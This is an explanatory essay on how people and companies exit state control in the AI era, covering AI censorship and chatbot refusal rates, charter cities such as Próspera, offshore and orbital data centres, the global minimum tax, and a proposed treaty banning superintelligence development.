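The United States has cut its support for people trying to get information across borders. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency that funds Voice of America and Radio Free Asia to shrink to the legal minimum. Voice of America put almost all its staff on leave, and Radio Free Asia stopped producing news at the end of October. Radio Free Asia resumed some broadcasts to China in early 2026, after Congress approved new money.

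The agency also tried to end its grant to the Open Technology Fund, which pays for tools that get around censorship. The fund sued and recovered at least part of its money. The fund said in 2024 that the VPNs it supported served about 46 million people a month. If a free VPN closes, a mildly curious user may not bother to find another, though a determined dissident may.

### What AI changes

AI makes censorship cheaper. Keyword filters miss jokes and allusions, while human censors are slow and expensive. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flagged sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Nobody has established who built the system.

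Such a system could cost little. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens. As a rough calculation, if checking one post uses 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $0.10, a government could check a billion posts for $50,000. Using larger models or checking images would cost more.

The same models make foreign writing easier to understand. The students in Beijing who used their free access tended to have better English, and Chen and Yang chose The New York Times for their quizzes partly because it had a free Chinese edition. Automatic translation now lets someone who knows only Chinese read almost any foreign newspaper they can reach. A chatbot could also show foreign reports to people who didn't know to look for them, which might have some of the same effect as the quizzes. But AI can also produce endless entertainment, which people in Dresden might have preferred to the news.

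Much of what people can learn from a chatbot depends on which one they use. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to test each model on questions it should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95 percent.

In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Some of the models tested are now several generations old, so the exact rates may differ for current models.

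A model can also answer a question by repeating its government's position. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The centre has an interest in making American models look better, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

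American models have political leanings too, and these can depend on the language of the question. In 2024 Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe thousands of political figures, then judged how favourable the descriptions were. Critics of the Chinese government, such as the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, were described more favourably when the questions were in English than in Chinese. People who use the same foreign chatbot in different languages may therefore get answers with different political leanings.

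Both governments and companies block models by country. China doesn't let the public use ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't offer its services there either. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers who had found ways to connect to its models. This restriction may be meant to protect American technology, but it also makes it harder for people in China to get answers from a foreign model. Democracies also block some models. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores.

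Open-weight models are much harder to keep out, because they work without an internet connection. A small model fits on a laptop and contains a compressed version of a vast amount of foreign writing. Under China's standard, companies that offer public chatbots are to build them on models registered with the government, but this does little to stop people from using foreign models privately.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so they can also spread the Chinese government's version of events to other countries, but users can change them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about some 300 topics censored in China. Retraining can add a government's views as easily as it can remove them, and most users would struggle to tell which had happened.

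An offline model also contains no information about events after its training. During a shutdown, someone in Tehran could use it to learn about the East German strikes of 1953, but not about a protest happening across town.

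## Próspera and other attempts to found new jurisdictions

People can learn from foreign news how others live, but to live that way themselves they need a government that allows it. If the AI poles and the countries between them offer too few choices, one answer is to found more jurisdictions.

Founders have tried four main forms. A special economic zone is an area where a state sets lower taxes or different business rules. The UN's trade and development body counted nearly 5,400 in 2019. A charter city has many of its own laws and sometimes its own courts. The economist Paul Romer, who popularised the idea, wanted a poor country to provide the land and a well-governed foreign country to guarantee the rules. MacAskill supports such cities as social experiments. A seastead is a permanent home at sea, ideally outside any state's territory. A network state, as the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan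 describes it, begins as an online community, buys land in several countries and eventually seeks diplomatic recognition.

### Próspera's law and its repeal

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, is probably the closest anyone has come to a charter city. Honduras changed its constitution in 2011 to allow such zones, and opponents filed more than 50 legal challenges. The Supreme Court struck the law down in October 2012. Two months later Congress removed four judges who had opposed the law, and in January 2013 it amended the constitution again to create similar zones called ZEDEs. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account hostile to the zones, calls the dismissals a coup. Romer had already left the project, complaining that the government withheld information from its oversight committee.

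A ZEDE could set its own taxes, customs rules and labour law, and run its own courts and police, though Honduran criminal law still applied. Próspera opened in 2020. Businesses there can choose a foreign country's regulations from an approved list or propose their own, and a private arbitration centre settles disputes. The company behind the zone, Honduras Próspera, appoints four of the nine council members. Important decisions need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the five elected members can't make them alone.

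Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022 but never finished repealing the constitutional provisions. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole framework, which it had upheld in 2014, had been unconstitutional from the start. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025) calls the 2024 court "stacked", and each side accuses the other of choosing the judges.

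### The investors' claim

In December 2022 Honduras Próspera and two related companies took Honduras to arbitration at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. They argue that Honduras guaranteed the zone's legal framework for 50 years. Part of their argument is that Honduras's treaty with Kuwait promises Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stable rules, and that a trade agreement entitles American investors to treatment at least as good. They want their rights in the zone restored or, failing that, compensation.

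The Próspera claimants first sought close to $10.8 billion from Honduras (Reuters, 2024), about two-thirds of the country's annual budget (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Honduras threatens withdrawal from investment dispute tribunal over $11 billion claim*). By April 2026 they were seeking $1.6 billion (Mealey's, *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal*, 2026), or roughly a tenth of that budget. Some later articles still give the old figure.

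Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but this did not cancel the claim. President Nasry Asfura, whose party governed when Congress created the zones, has since brought the country back into ICSID, effective 16 August 2026 (El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026)).

Próspera still operates, although its legal basis is void under Honduran law. It warns on its website of heightened risks of expropriation, violence and property damage. In September 2026 it swore in its own "civil prosecutor". The Honduran state's chief lawyer responded with a criminal complaint against him and another person, alleging treason and usurpation of public functions. Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, also reports that the arbitrators planned to inspect the investments in October. After the complaint, Próspera asked the government for talks, according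 to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

Romer's plan relied on a foreign government to hold the host country to its promises, whereas Próspera has only an arbitration treaty. Arbitrators can order the host to pay damages for breaking its promises, but they can't force it to keep the zone open.

### Why Shenzhen succeeded

Shenzhen, the usual example of a successful zone, began partly as a response to exit. In the 1970s tens of thousands of people fled this part of southern China for Hong Kong, where wages were far higher. When officials told Deng Xiaoping about this in 1977, he said that policy was to blame and that troops could not solve the problem. In 1980 the central government made Shenzhen a special economic zone, with lower taxes and more freedom for foreign investors.

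The Chinese state was heavily involved in Shenzhen. It sent about 20,000 army engineers to build the city, and for decades it required people from the rest of China to get a permit to enter the zone. When conservatives in the party attacked the reforms, Deng went to Shenzhen in 1992 to defend them. No Honduran leader could protect Próspera in this way, because the next election could bring an opponent to power.

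Shenzhen could experiment only as far as the national leadership allowed. Its special rules covered business but not politics, so a dissident from Beijing would have been no safer there.

### A floating home and a wartime fort

In early 2019 an American, Chad Elwartowski, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, lived in a small floating home just over 12 nautical miles off Phuket. They believed it was in international waters. In April the Thai navy towed it away, and the authorities accused the couple of violating Thailand's sovereignty, a crime that can carry the death penalty. The two had already fled. A country's territorial waters end 12 nautical miles from its coast, but under the law of the sea it also controls artificial structures up to 200 nautical miles out.

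Sealand, a disused wartime fort off the English coast, has lasted longer. Roy Bates, a pirate radio operator, occupied it in 1967 and declared it a country. In 2000 a company called HavenCo opened a data centre there and offered to host almost anything that other countries prohibited. It attracted perhaps a dozen customers, mostly gambling sites, and was failing within three years.

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who has studied HavenCo's collapse, points out that a company trying to escape other countries' laws still needs law of its own. When HavenCo fell out with the Bates family, the family took over the business, and there was no independent court to stop it. Britain could also have shut the platform at any time, at least after 1987, when it extended its territorial waters past Sealand.

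### The Network School leaves Malaysia

In 2024, Srinivasan opened the Network School in Forest City, a mostly empty Chinese-built development in Malaysia, near Singapore. For $1,500 a month, members got a room, meals and technology workshops. Malaysia's digital minister praised the campus in April 2026 (Ang, 2026, *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron*).

In July activists accused the school of bringing in Israelis, whom Malaysia generally bars, on other countries' passports. Immigration officers checked 266 foreigners from 40 countries and found that all had valid documents (Malaysiakini's *Immigration Department looking into Forest City 'Network School'* (2026)). Srinivasan froze a planned 500 million ringgit (about $120 million) expansion and asked for assurances that the controversy would not recur (The Star's *Network School puts RM500mil investment in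 Malaysia on hold* (2026)).

The city council closed the school a few days later. Its stated reasons were that one unit had no business licence, that the school used another for unapproved activities and that a signboard differed from the approved design (Shah (2026), *Tech commune Network School in Malaysia’s Johor ordered to cease operations*). The day before, the digital minister had said the school followed all procedures (MalaysiaNow (2026)).

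On 22 July, the day the closure took effect, Srinivasan signed an agreement with Kazakhstan, and by November the school had launched a branch in Astana with the president's support (Kemelova (2026), in *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch*). The organisation found a new host quickly, but some members went home, according to CNA's *‘Hopes dashed’* (2026). Threatening to withhold investment did not make Malaysia treat the school better. Kazakhstan is one of the countries that bought internet filters from Geedge.

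### How many people these places hold

| Place | People |
|---|---|
| Shenzhen | About 300,000 in 1979, more than 17 million now |
| Próspera | About 2,000 residents in 2024 |
| Network School in Malaysia | 266 foreigners checked in July 2026 |
| Sealand | Usually one or two caretakers |
| Floating home off Thailand | 2 |

Press reports gave Próspera about 2,000 residents, but most were e-residents, who register online and may never visit. Even if all of them had moved there from elsewhere in Honduras, the country would have lost only about 0.02 percent of its population, far too few people to put pressure on a government, let alone on an AI power. A small place could still give refuge to a few people, or preserve ideas that larger countries suppress.

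### The case for founding more

Patri Friedman, who co-founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008, sees government as an industry with very few suppliers, because starting a country is almost impossible and changing countries is expensive. With floating homes, a new government could start without conquering land, and a family that disliked its government could tow its house to another. In the circle model, this would raise n, the number of governments, and lower t, the cost of moving.

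Advocates also value experiments. Nobody knows in advance which rules work best, and a small zone can try an idea without imposing it on a whole country. In Próspera, for example, the American company Minicircle has sold a gene therapy that American regulators have not approved. If such an experiment goes wrong, it harms fewer people than a national policy would. (An experiment with dangerous AI or a contagious virus would not stay so small.)

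They also appeal to consent, because everyone who moves to Próspera signs a contract with it, whereas people are born into most states without agreeing to anything. Honduras Próspera adds that the zone was meant to bring jobs and investment to a poor country through better government, and that investors will not build a city under rules that the next president can abolish.

Hope and Ludlow (2025), in *Farewell to Westphalia*, want communities organised through blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep and no single one controls, to take over much of what states do. They argue that centralised government leads to tyranny and corruption and has a single point of failure. A blockchain could hold public archives that are hard to censor, and smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs, could carry out a government's promises.

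Hope and Ludlow devote a chapter to "exit, exile and access". Exit and access need to go together, because the right to leave a community is worth little to someone whom no other community will admit. Joining an online community is easy, but it doesn't give a refugee anywhere to live. A blockchain can show who owns a gold mine, to use one of the book's examples, but someone still has to keep armed intruders out. Hope and Ludlow accept that a community must enforce its decisions, even if it does so through private firms.

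### Objections from the host country

New jurisdictions tend to attract people who already have choices. A year at the Network School in Malaysia cost $18,000, more than the country's economic output per person. Minicircle's treatment in Próspera cost about $25,000. Neither place was designed for people fleeing persecution without money.

The argument from consent also does not cover people who never signed. Residents of Crawfish Rock, a poor fishing village next to Próspera, feared losing their land because the law let the government expropriate property for a zone. Próspera promised not to use this power. The Intercept (2024) objects that investors made a deal with a corrupt government, Hondurans voted that government out, and the investors then used arbitration to hold the country to the deal.

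A serious objection to the 50-year guarantee is that it would bind about a dozen later governments, since Honduran presidents serve four-year terms. Investors reasonably want rules that outlast one election, but rules that voters cannot change for half a century are a small version of value lock-in. A shorter guarantee, approved in a referendum, would have been easier to defend and might have been harder to repeal.

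### What a real alternative would need

To protect people from an AI power, a new jurisdiction would need to be able to defend itself or have a protector. It would also need computing power, recognition by other states and a willingness to admit poor people.

None of the small projects could defend itself, and even a city council was able to close the Network School. Diplomatic recognition matters because residents need passports that other countries accept, and businesses need access to banks. A jurisdiction can survive without wide recognition, as Taiwan does with only about a dozen states recognising it. But Taiwan has its own army, American support and the world's most important chip factories, and a charter city would start with none of these.

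A new jurisdiction would probably depend on one of the AI powers for computing capacity, as the Emirati company G42 does. Ang notes that Kazakhstan, the Network School's new host, plans a one-gigawatt data centre campus with partners such as Nvidia. The campus's chip supply would depend on American export policy.

Only Shenzhen admitted poor people in large numbers, because its factories needed them. Even there, about two-thirds of residents in 2020 lacked local household registration, which limited their access to schools and other services. A new city whose machines did most of the work would have less reason to admit poor people.

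### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Some people hope that computers could be moved outside the AI powers' jurisdictions even if people can't. In 2023, as part of an art project, a company called Del Complex advertised barges full of AI chips that would be sovereign states, beyond the reach of AI regulation. Real floating and underwater data centres have mostly stayed near a coast, where they can connect to power and cables.

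Orbital data centre projects are small so far. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and Google planned two test satellites for early 2027. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need about 10,000 times the power of the International Space Station.

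Neither the sea nor space is free of national law.

| Location | Whose law applies |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 nautical miles from a coast | The coastal state's |
| Fixed platform 12 to 200 miles out | The coastal state's |
| Ship on the high seas | The state whose flag it flies |
| Satellite | The state that registered it |

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so an American company's satellite would give its customers little protection from an American order like the one against Anthropic. The United States, Russia, China and India have shown that they can destroy satellites. An orbital computer could preserve a banned archive or AI model for a time, but people could not take refuge there.

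A ship has more freedom, because its owner can register it in Panama or Liberia and change the flag later. If it flies no flag, any country's navy may board it. The ship would also need chips, repairs, fuel and paying customers, most of them from countries that could forbid the trade. In 1967, Britain made it a crime to supply pirate radio ships or advertise on them from Britain, and almost all the stations had closed by the day the law took effect.

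## The global minimum tax: governments agreeing to close an exit

Governments can agree to make leaving less worthwhile, as they have done with company taxes. A multinational can move profits abroad without moving anyone. For example, a subsidiary in a low-tax country can own the group's patents and charge the rest of the group for using them. Because moving profits costs so little, governments competed hard by cutting tax rates. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman found that the world's average corporate tax rate fell from 49 percent in 1985 to 24 percent in 2018. They estimated that multinationals shifted about 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015.

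In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15 percent for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The minimum applies separately in each country where a group operates, as Crowe's *OECD Pillar 2 Side-by-Side Package* explains, so a high tax bill in France can't make up for a low one in Bermuda.

### How the top-up tax works

Suppose a company's home country taxes profits at 25 percent and a haven taxes them at 5 percent. The company has €100 million of profit that it could book in either place. (Amounts are in millions of euros.)

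| Situation | Haven collects | Home country collects | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit stays at home | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Profit moves, no agreement | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Profit moves, haven stays out of the agreement | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Profit moves, haven adopts the minimum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Governments can collect the missing €10 million in three ways, in this order:

1. The haven collects it through a domestic top-up tax.
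2. If the haven doesn't, the country of the parent company does, under the "income inclusion rule".
3. If that country doesn't either, other members where the group has staff and assets share the bill, under the "undertaxed profits rule".

The second and third steps don't require the haven's consent. The third also applies when a company moves its headquarters to the haven. If France has 60 percent of the staff and 40 percent of the assets that the group has in the countries applying the rule, it collects half of the €10 million.

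The company in the example still saves €10 million by moving its profit, because its home rate is above the minimum. The agreement only removes the gain from being taxed below 15 percent. If the home country also charged 15 percent, moving the profit would save nothing.

A haven that keeps its rate at 5 percent now loses €10 million to another government without saving the company any tax, so it is better off collecting the money itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 percent in 2025. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates introduced domestic top-up taxes the same year.

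The top-up tax is slightly lower for companies that move real operations. The rules exempt profit equal to a share of local payroll and physical assets, and that share is due to fall to 5 percent by 2033. At that rate, a company with €200 million of payroll and buildings in the haven could exempt €10 million of profit, which would reduce its top-up from €10 million to €9 million.

### Results so far, and the American exemption

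Most EU countries, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia apply the tax, many of them since 2024. China joined the 2021 agreement but had not enacted the tax by the end of 2025. In January 2024 OECD economists estimated that the tax would raise $155–192 billion a year, or 6.5–8.1 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue, and cut profit taxed below 15 percent by about 80 percent. The first returns, for 2024, were due as early as June 2026, according to Grant Thornton, so there is little evidence yet of what the tax has raised.

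The United States agreed to the plan in 2021, but Congress never passed it. Grant Thornton notes that American companies could face top-up taxes abroad solely because their own country had not adopted the rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries that imposed these top-up taxes. The G7 agreed in June to exempt American corporate groups, and Congress dropped the proposed increase.

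The wider group of more than 140 jurisdictions accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026, on the grounds that American law already taxes these companies enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). The exemption covers the second and third steps but not domestic top-up taxes, according to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*. Each member must adopt it in its own law, and the EU has confirmed that it applies there (Fenwick, *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals*, 2026).

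American law is looser because it averages a company's foreign taxes across countries. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a haven that charges 5 percent and another €100 million in a country that charges 25 percent. Its average tax rate is 15 percent, so the United States would usually collect nothing more. A Japanese group with the same profits would owe a top-up of €10 million.

Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expect domestic top-up taxes to become the main way of enforcing the minimum. For American groups, that leaves enforcement largely to the havens. A haven that repealed its top-up tax would lose revenue from Japanese companies to Japan, but it might attract enough American profit to offset the loss. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, attributed about 40 percent of the world's profit shifting in 2022 to American multinationals, so the temptation to repeal could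 be large.

Somin, who opposes the tax because it suppresses competition between governments, predicted in his Cato Institute essay that it was unlikely to succeed without a world government or another body able to coerce states. He was right about the United States, but dozens of other countries adopted the tax without such a body because each could collect the top-up from companies within its reach. The agreement worked against Bermuda, which could not retaliate, but its members gave way to the United States, which could hurt them more than the tax would help them.

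### Proposed agreements on dangerous AI

A government could try to attract AI developers by allowing what other countries forbid. Researchers have drafted agreements to prevent this. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all intellectual tasks) would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs using more than 10^24 computing operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval for runs above 10^22.

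Several clauses would affect people and countries trying to stay outside the limits:

| Subject | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Existing chips | Members register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips within 120 days and open it to monitoring |
| Moving chips | Members give 14 days' notice and wait for approval |
| Non-members | Members normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them |
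| Research | Members ban work that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including teaching and publishing it |
| Researchers | Inspectors may interview them and monitor where they work |

The clause on non-members serves the same purpose as the top-up tax. Members can't forbid an outside country to host a banned project, but they control most of the chips the project would need. A country that joins can keep its AI chips and buy more, just as a haven that adopts the minimum tax keeps the revenue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a narrower "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would deny large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards.

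An AI agreement would have to be much tighter than the tax, because a ban on superintelligence fails if one project succeeds, while a minimum tax that misses some companies still raises money from the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. An exemption for either power, like the American one from the minimum tax, would make the ban ineffective. The draft allows sanctions against outsiders who go ahead anyway and, if those fail, other action to disrupt the project.

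Limits on chips also weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a factor of about six, which would shorten that time to about two and a half years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, so it also applies to individual researchers.

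### Where American and Chinese talks stand

The two governments are far from such an agreement. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Trump and Xi both rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

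Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

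Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to chips the same week, and that the leaders were due to meet next in Miami in mid-December. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

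These steps show that the two powers can agree on something about AI while competing over chips, but none of them limits what either country may build or affects third countries or researchers.

### The case for closing the exit, and the case against

Supporters of a ban see a haven as the main danger. Someone who flees to lower taxes or freer speech mostly affects their own life, but a company that flees to a country where it may build superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who chose to live under stricter rules. That risk is an extreme case of the spillovers that Tiebout's model leaves out.

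Critics of global government worry that governments could use the same powers for other purposes. Somin argues that strong international institutions can become a world state without being called one, and that constitutional limits on central power often fail in a crisis. An agreement that tracks chips, monitors researchers and punishes outsiders would give two governments much of what they need to shut down other havens too.

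Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their argument is serious for anyone who shares their view of the risk, but they compare the agreement only with an uncontrolled race, and they don't show that the United States and China would use the new powers only against AI projects.

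Some details of the draft would worry an exile. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and a researcher's "home state" could oversee the interviews. A Uyghur computer scientist in Canada might have to answer questions from the government she fled, which would also receive reports on where she worked. One clause requires the coalition's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but a later one requires it to withhold nothing from the United States and China, so a Chinese whistleblower would need to know which clause prevails.

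### Stopping projects without trapping people

The minimum tax shows that governments can close an exit for companies without closing it for people. An accountant can still move to Bermuda, and her employer's tax bill doesn't affect her right to go. Limits on chips could work in much the same way, because a banned project needs thousands of chips and a refugee needs none. (Refugees in non-member countries could still suffer, since Scher and colleagues mention cutting those countries off from foreign AI services as a possible further step.)

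Researchers are the difficult case because they carry knowledge with them, as Qian Xuesen did. The draft's articles on research restrict what work researchers may do but don't restrict where they live. If a researcher moves from one member country to another, the same ban applies in both, so neither has a reason to stop the move. Only moves to non-members would create a new risk. If nearly every country joined, governments would have little need for exit bans, but anyone who objected to the agreement would have almost nowhere to go.

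A protected right to leave would need to be stronger than the one in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows exceptions for national security. The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving only because they hold state secrets. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for refusing a travel passport to a man who had worked for a rocket developer. An AI treaty could include this principle and allow a travel ban only if a court found evidence that a particular person meant to join a forbidden project. Unlike a technology ban under China's Order No. 841, the travel ban could lapse after a year unless the court renewed it.

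Members could also pay researchers to stay. Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each $1 million would cost $5 billion a year, far less than those companies spend on data centres.

The treaty would need a ban on returning people to persecution, because it would create a new crime that governments could accuse their exiles of. A footnote in the draft suggests that members might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. China has already used terrorism charges against Uyghurs abroad, and a charge of planning human extinction would be harder for a host country to ignore. Members could agree to try suspects where they are found instead of sending them home, as the UN Convention against Torture allows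 for people accused of torture. The draft already promises asylum and travel documents to whistleblowers and their families, and it could extend that protection to other people at risk.

Expiry dates are harder to get right. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until advanced AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Developers could prepare for a fixed end date and might start racing again as it approached. One solution is to let the powers over people expire sooner than the limits on chips. For instance, the chip register could last for 25 years, while the interviews and job monitoring ended after three years unless members voted to renew them. Renewal can become routine, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

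Someone would also have to enforce these safeguards. In the draft, the United States and China initially make up the whole executive council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Neither would be a reliable judge of its own exit bans, so enforcement would have to fall to courts and governments elsewhere. Even a clause that nobody can enforce may help a government that wants to let people go. In 1989, for example, Hungary's duties under the refugee convention gave it a legal reason to suspend its promise to East Germany.
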